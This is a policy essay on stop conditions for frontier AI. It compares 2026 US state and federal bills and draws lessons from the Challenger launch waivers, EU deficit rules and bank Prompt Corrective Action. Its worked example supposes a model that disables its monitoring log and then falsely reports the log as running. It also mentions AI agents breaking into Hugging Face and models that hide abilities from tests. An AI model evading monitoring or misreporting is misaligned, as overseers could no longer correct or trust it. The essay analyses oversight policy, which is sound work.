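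Uniformity is a good reason to share definitions and reporting forms, because companies then don't have to prepare two versions of the same document. It is a weaker reason to drop the ban, because California had no rule that conflicted with it. New York also accepted other differences from California, keeping its shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations.

The ban may briefly have been in effect. The June text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been 19 March 2026. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

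The one remaining prohibition bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pays a share of the new office's costs. This trigger is precise but unrelated to how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The office can add reporting requirements.

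Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Stop powers return in 2026

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that Governor Newsom commissioned, published on 18 November 2026. The report recommends that California be able to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns when a catastrophe is imminent. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

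Five federal proposals would go further than SB 53, in very different ways.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A finding that a model is dangerous | The government may block the model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Mainly the government, since release needs no prior approval | Introduced in July; revised version released in November |
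| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | No release without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer, to obtain approval | Proposed by one senator; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government safety standards, or unacceptable danger | The government may block the model or limit how fast capabilities grow | The commerce secretary and government evaluators | The developer must meet the standards; the secretary must justify blocking a model that meets them | Discussion draft |
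| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Congress sets the ban; a new Department of Artificial Intelligence polices it | The dispute would be over whether a system falls under the ban, not whether it is safe | Introduced in September; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government may block the model | A court | The government | Leaked in October; Anthropic said it would revise it |

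The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models.

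After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's November version instead adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and lets states keep stronger laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's version still contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block a model.

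Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His bill and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before in-house use and before release. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of these three bills in its current form.

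The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". No other text in the table grants a comparable power. In the earlier example, capping growth at 2 points a month instead of 4 would cut the safety margin from about 20 points to about 14, because the model could gain only 6 points between quarterly tests instead of 12. The company could then safely train closer to the limit, though it would take longer to reach it.

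The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the closest to a pure stop condition. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the ban would be permanent and that a Cabinet-level department would police the industry. Under the bill, "precursor" traits that other policies treat as warnings would be grounds for a ban, much as Pistillo's "penultimate redlines" would require a pause. These traits may cover too much, as Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. If the list already covers models in everyday use, it would need exceptions, and companies could dispute each one.

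Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026) gives the draft's threshold for a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the risk of such a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after criticism. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had reason to value that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. However, requiring an imminent risk would prevent the government from acting on most early warnings.

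The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe at 10 per cent. If the government had to persuade a court that catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose, and the developer could release the model. If the developer instead had to persuade a regulator, on the same evidence, that the chance was below 1 per cent, the developer would lose and the model would stay unreleased.

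### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The accord's name does not refer to the systems Sanders wants to ban.

On 3 December, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare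 to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

These deadlines are as precise as any in the bills and fall much sooner. They govern who checks a company and how it organises itself, but do not set a level of danger at which it must stop. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

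The auditors could still be useful if Congress acts later, because a regulator would start with people who already knew the companies' systems. Their usefulness largely depends on whether they can publish their findings or tell the government when a company ignores their advice.

### One warning sign under every rule

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $400 million. During routine internal coding work, the model switches off the log the company uses to monitor it, then reports that the log is running. Nobody is harmed. The company plans to release the model in 30 days. Its published framework forbids the release of any model that has evaded monitoring until an internal safety committee approves new safeguards.

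Under SB 1047, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Nearly four weeks before the planned release, the attorney general could then have asked a court to block it and to stop the in-house coding. New York's original text would have worked much the same way. In both states, the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable, and one disabled log might not have been enough. But the attorney general would have learned of the problem in time to investigate.

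The federal proposals differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release would go ahead on day 30 unless the regulator intervened, so the regulator would need to hear about the log before then. The discussion draft that preceded the bill shows how easily the regulator could fail to hear. Its definition of a reportable incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Under the MONITOR Act, the release would wait for approval, although the company could probably keep using the model in-house.

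Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators working inside the company might notice the missing log themselves. The commerce secretary could block the release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require more human oversight of the in-house work. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law. The timing of most other measures is a weakness because they would start 18 months later, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

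The Sanders bill could stop the model earlier than any of these, because its pause covers advanced development, not just release. If the pause did not cover this model, the outcome would depend on whether evading a monitor counted as a precursor trait. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that the incident made a catastrophe imminent. The government would probably fail, so the release would proceed on schedule.

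Of these texts, only SB 53 and the Accord applied in early December 2026. Under SB 53, the company would have 15 days to report the deception, but only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did. The Office of Emergency Services could pass the report to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a delay. From January, New York's amended law will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it won't add a power to order a delay either. An auditor hired under the Accord might object to the release, but the Accord's commitments are voluntary.

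The remaining restriction is the company's own framework. If the company released the model without the committee's approval, California could sue it afterwards. The release would comply with the framework if the committee approved the safeguards on day 29, or if the company deleted the rule and published its reasons.

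## Hard limits in spaceflight, public budgets and banking

AI companies' safety frameworks date only from 2023, and few of their stop conditions have faced more than one real test. Some limits outside AI have much longer records. NASA formally restricted shuttle launches in 1985, then waived the restriction for flight after flight until it lost Challenger. The European Union has capped its members' budget deficits at 3 per cent of GDP since the 1990s. It fined no country for exceeding the cap in the euro's first 25 years, but the cap probably reduced deficits. Since the early 1990s, US law has required regulators to close banks that have almost run out of capital. Regulators have usually done so on time, but at great cost.

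### Burned seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the design allowed for no erosion.

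In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. NASA did not discuss the damage at the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

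After more damage in February 1984, engineers set a limit. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. Marshall recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". The margin was about 5 per cent, and it relied on a calculation about a joint that, according to the commission, neither organisation fully understood.

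In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second, backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA required systems like this to survive one failure, but it waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983, days before the next launch. Managers still cited the second ring as a reason to fly.

### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

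On a flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, near the booster's exhaust, never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas also burned the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a problem this serious constrained launches until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight.

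The constraint was written as a stop condition, but Mulloy told the commission that it meant presenting data at each readiness review to show that the latest damage was within past experience. In practice, it was a warning indicator that led to a review. Mulloy also had the authority to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row.

NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the managers there apparently never learned of this one. The commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing for a readiness review.

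The constraint was also too narrow. Marshall applied it to the nozzle joint but not to the field joints, which connected the booster's segments, although engineers had relied on similar calculations for both. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for one joint should have cast doubt on the other. On 28 January 1986 a field joint on Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

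By then Marshall's tracking system no longer showed a constraint. Marshall had asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and a Thiokol engineer requested closure of this one while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. Asked why, he testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger therefore flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

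The flight records contained another warning that nobody had identified. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The night before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no clear relationship with temperature.

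### Normalization of deviance and its critics

The best-known explanation is the "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. Vaughan rejected the view that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept making small fixes, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

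Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she first looked for broken rules because she considered them essential to misconduct. She concluded that the launch decision was a mistake. The history of the waivers partly supports her, because NASA's procedures allowed managers to waive a constraint and Mulloy used those procedures.

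Vaughan's account faces good objections. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the commission's harsher conclusion, that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Some engineers also did not see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" Vaughan's explanation fits the official reviews better than it fits these engineers. But the official view was still that the risk was acceptable. In August, between the two warnings, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

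Hindsight is another difficulty, because engineers often relax a limit for good reasons when they get better data, and until something goes wrong this can look like normalization. One way to tell the two apart is to see what an organisation does when its own prediction fails. NASA blamed the 1985 erosion on a leak test that might have missed a faulty seal, and raised the test pressure. This made the test better at finding faulty seals, but NASA and Thiokol both knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Ring damage in the nozzle joints had occurred on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure and 56 per cent at the next, and it occurred on 88 per cent at the highest.

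Most AI developers have a similar weakness to Marshall's, because the people who apply a limit, or their superiors, can also approve exceptions to it. The commission noted that nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference the day before the launch. A developer could require someone outside the project to agree to each waiver, and could cancel earlier approvals if the prediction behind them proved wrong. But measurement is harder for AI developers. NASA recovered most of its boosters and could measure the burns to a thousandth of an inch. A developer has to infer whether a model has a dangerous ability from tests that the model may fail even if it has the ability.

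### Europe's 3 per cent limit

Unlike Mulloy, who could lift his own launch constraint, an EU country cannot officially excuse its own deficit. But the countries bound by the deficit limit vote on whether to enforce it, which has weakened it in a different way.

The figure of 3 per cent had a political origin. French budget officials chose it in the early 1980s, when France's deficit was about 2.6 per cent of GDP and cutting it to 2 per cent seemed politically too harsh. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 adopted the number along with a debt limit of 60 per cent of GDP, and simple arithmetic connects the two. If a government runs the same deficit every year, as a share of GDP, its debt eventually settles at roughly

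debt ratio = deficit ÷ growth rate of GDP

where growth includes inflation. A deficit of 3 per cent and growth of 5 per cent give a debt of 60 per cent. If growth is only 2 per cent, the same deficit leads to a debt of 150 per cent. A fast-growing country could therefore break the deficit limit for years and stay within the debt limit, while a slow-growing one could obey the first and still break the second.

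The Stability and Growth Pact, which EU governments agreed in 1997, set out how to enforce the limit. It also set countries the medium-term target of a budget "close to balance or in surplus", as quoted by de Haan, Berger and Jansen. This target left a margin of about 3 points, meant to keep a country under the limit during an ordinary recession. If a country exceeded the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would recommend action, and member states' finance ministers would vote on each step. Countries that used the euro could eventually face fines.

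By 2003 France and Germany were both over the EU's limit on budget deficits. The European Commission recommended that the EU's finance ministers declare the two countries' efforts inadequate and order them to do more. On 25 November the ministers fell short of the majority needed to do so and agreed to put both cases on hold. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the agreement because the ministers had departed from the procedure in the treaty. But the court also held that they had been free not to adopt the Commission's recommendations, so it could not make them vote for enforcement.

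Governments then loosened the pact. The 2005 reform kept the 3 per cent limit but gave countries longer deadlines and more excuses for exceeding it. Before, a recession automatically excused a deficit only if the economy shrank by at least 2 per cent in a year. Under the reform, any contraction could count, as could a long period of very slow growth. After the euro crisis, a 2011 reform tightened the enforcement rules by letting some penalties proceed unless a large majority of countries voted against them. But in 2016, when Spain and Portugal became the first countries to face such fines, the EU set both fines at zero.

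The 2024 reform also kept the 3 per cent limit. It gives each country a spending path over four years, or up to seven if the country promises reforms and investment. It cut fines to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, which is up to €1.5 billion for an economy of €3 trillion. The previous standard fine of 0.2 per cent would have been €6 billion. Smaller fines deter less if governments expect to pay them, but governments may be more willing to impose them on one another.

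### What the limit did to deficits

*Bunching at 3 Percent*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Caselli and Wingender, 2018), reports that only 11 of the EU's 27 members were within both the deficit and debt limits in 2008, just before the global financial crisis. Even so, Caselli and Wingender found that the deficit limit had a considerable effect. They used data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017, and compared country-years (one country in one year) that were subject to the limit with those that were not.

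The two groups differed in many ways, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Caselli and Wingender estimated the probability *p* that a country would adopt the limit in a given year from its past deficits, debt, income, trade and other characteristics. They then gave each country-year without the limit a weight:

weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A country-year with an 80 per cent probability of adoption gets a weight of four, and one with a 20 per cent probability gets a weight of a quarter. The weighted group therefore resembles the countries that adopted the limit, and its budgets provide an estimate of what theirs would have been without it.

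The limit drew almost 20 per cent of the sample into a range from a deficit of 4.3 per cent of GDP to a surplus of 3.3 per cent. In about 86 per cent of these cases, the government would otherwise have had a larger deficit, and in the rest a larger surplus. Budget balances improved by 1.5 per cent of GDP on average, and by about twice as much where deficits were worst. The range includes deficits above the limit, so some governments apparently reduced their deficits because of the rule while still breaking it.

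This is a wide band rather than a spike just below 3 per cent, so it is not evidence of gaming. Many countries adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so some of the estimated effect could come from membership. Caselli and Wingender consider this unlikely given the characteristics they controlled for, but they did not study how the limit changed governments' behaviour. Voters or lenders may have punished large deficits even when ministers did not.

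There is better evidence of gaming in public budgets. The European Commission's forecasts for euro countries tend to be too optimistic when a deficit is at risk of exceeding the EU's limit of 3 per cent of GDP. The same bias does not appear for EU countries outside the euro, which do not face fines. In spring 2009 Greece estimated that year's deficit at 3.7 per cent of GDP. Later that year it raised the estimate to 12.5 per cent.

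The limit probably worked best when a country could lose something it wanted by breaking it. In *New evidence on the effectiveness of Europe's fiscal restrictions*, Poplawski Ribeiro (2008) found that both the treaty and the pact helped reduce excessive deficits in the 11 euro countries studied, but the effect was clearer in the treaty period. During much of that period, governments were trying to qualify for the euro. Once they had joined, nobody could realistically expel them.

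An industry pact on AI could face the same problem the ministers did, because developers that expected to need leniency later would have a reason to excuse a rival now. The EU's experience also suggests that a public limit can influence behaviour even if its enforcers rarely punish anyone. But deficits have a common definition, and the EU's statistics office checks national figures every year. AI developers have no comparable shared measure, so voters, customers and investors would find it much harder to tell which developers had exceeded a limit.

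### The ladder for American banks

US bank regulators have a clearer duty to act than Europe's finance ministers. During the 1980s, the regulators often let weak banks stay open, hoping they would recover. Between 1980 and 1994, more than 2,900 banks and savings institutions closed or needed financial help. Many that were close to failure had reason to gamble, because their owners would keep any gains while the deposit insurance fund would cover much of the loss.

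Congress responded in 1991 with a system called Prompt Corrective Action, which is based on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, so it measures the losses the bank can absorb. Regulators compare capital with the bank's total assets (the leverage ratio) and with its assets weighted by risk. The table gives the ratios that applied during the 2008 crisis. Regulators have since raised some of them and added another.

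| Category | Total capital / Tier 1 capital / leverage | Main compulsory measures |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% / 6% / 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% / 4% / 4% | No new deposits through brokers without permission |
| Undercapitalised | Any ratio below 8% / 4% / 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Any ratio below 6% / 3% / 3% | Also limits on executives' pay and usually an order to raise capital |
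| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators take over the bank, normally within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital, the most dependable kind of capital, is mostly shareholders' equity. The first two ratios use risk-weighted assets. The restrictions begin automatically when a bank falls into a lower category, so regulators cannot delay them. A regulator can extend the 90 days only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and both record why. After 270 days, the bank can stay open only if the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

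Each step has legal consequences that the bank cannot choose or amend, unlike the early alerts at Google DeepMind. The last step has worked much as Congress intended. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, examined 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators resolved 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Regulators told the inspectors general that the "bright line" helped because state officials and bankers could easily understand it.

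### A limit that came too late

Meeting the deadline did not prevent large losses. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of a bank's assets, against 29.1 per cent for 25 banks that failed without first passing through the system. After the auditors adjusted for the banks' condition, the system appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

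This comparison misses some of the law's effects. All the banks were subject to the law, including the 25 that failed too suddenly to trigger it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital to avoid the restrictions, but the comparison covers only failed banks, so it leaves out any that survived because of that capital. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that average loss rates were higher than before the law. The inspectors general found the same in preliminary figures, though the 2008 crisis was unusually sudden and the FDIC warned that it was too early to compare.

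The main problem was using capital as the measure, because capital falls only after a bank has recognised its losses, and by then the bad loans may be years old. Take a bank with $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, all of it tangible equity. Its leverage ratio is 5 per cent, enough for the top category. If it then writes off $31 million of bad loans, about 3 per cent of its assets, it has $19 million of capital and $969 million of assets. Its ratio is now just under 2 per cent, which puts it in the lowest category.

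In 108 cases that the inspectors general reviewed, 20 banks dropped directly from one of the top two capital categories to the bottom one. Banks report their capital every quarter, so a fast decline could pass several thresholds between two reports. The intermediate categories were useful only if a bank's capital declined slowly enough for the bank to spend time in each one.

Errors in banks' own reports made the delay worse. Between 2008 and November 2010, about half of the worst-rated banks supervised by the FDIC had to make material corrections to their financial reports, which generally lowered their stated capital. The errors tended to make banks look safer than they were, as AI tests do when they miss part of a model's ability.

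### Earlier warnings and weaker responses

Examiners often noticed trouble long before a bank became undercapitalised. GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that more than 80 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median bank on those lists had been there for 631 days. In a separate group of 120 failed banks, the inspectors general found that the median bank became undercapitalised only 107 days before failure.

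But no one had to act when a bank was placed on a watch list. GAO found that regulators responded inconsistently, and in many cases did nothing until shortly before a bank failed or became undercapitalised. The agencies nearly always met compulsory deadlines, but were much less reliable when they had to decide whether a warning was serious enough to act on.

Congress had tried to make the earlier warnings compulsory too. The 1991 law required regulators to set numerical standards for the quality of a bank's assets and its earnings, and to take formal action against banks that fell short. After complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards in 1994, and regulators issued general guidelines instead. During the crisis, only one of the four federal regulators made much use of these guidelines, requiring 21 institutions to submit plans.

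Closing banks at the first warning would have been a mistake, as the inspectors general's figures show.

| Banks, January 2006 to March 2010 | Number | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| On the FDIC's list of problem banks but never undercapitalised | 679 | 25 (4%) |
| Undercapitalised at some point | 489 | 291 (60%) |

A rule that closed every problem bank would have closed 654 banks in the first row that had not failed. Some may have survived because regulators intervened early, since nearly all the problem banks in a sample were under formal orders. An early warning is therefore better suited to a compulsory but milder response, such as a limit on growth, than to closure. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding such triggers, and the regulators generally agreed. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing the capital ratios with a measure that would identify weak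 banks sooner, based on nonperforming assets such as loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

Lawmakers could copy much of this for AI by setting compulsory steps before a stop, giving an outside regulator a deadline and preventing companies from changing the thresholds themselves. Evidence for the thresholds would be harder to get. GAO could test its warning signs against 295 bank failures that occurred in less than five years, and researchers had already studied hundreds from the 1980s. An AI regulator would have to choose its first thresholds without a comparable record of catastrophes.

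A late stop is also easier to recover from in banking than in AI. The insurance fund repaid depositors and had a deficit of almost $21 billion at the end of 2009, but its balance was positive again by mid-2011. Money could not undo the harm from a model that had already helped someone release a dangerous pathogen.
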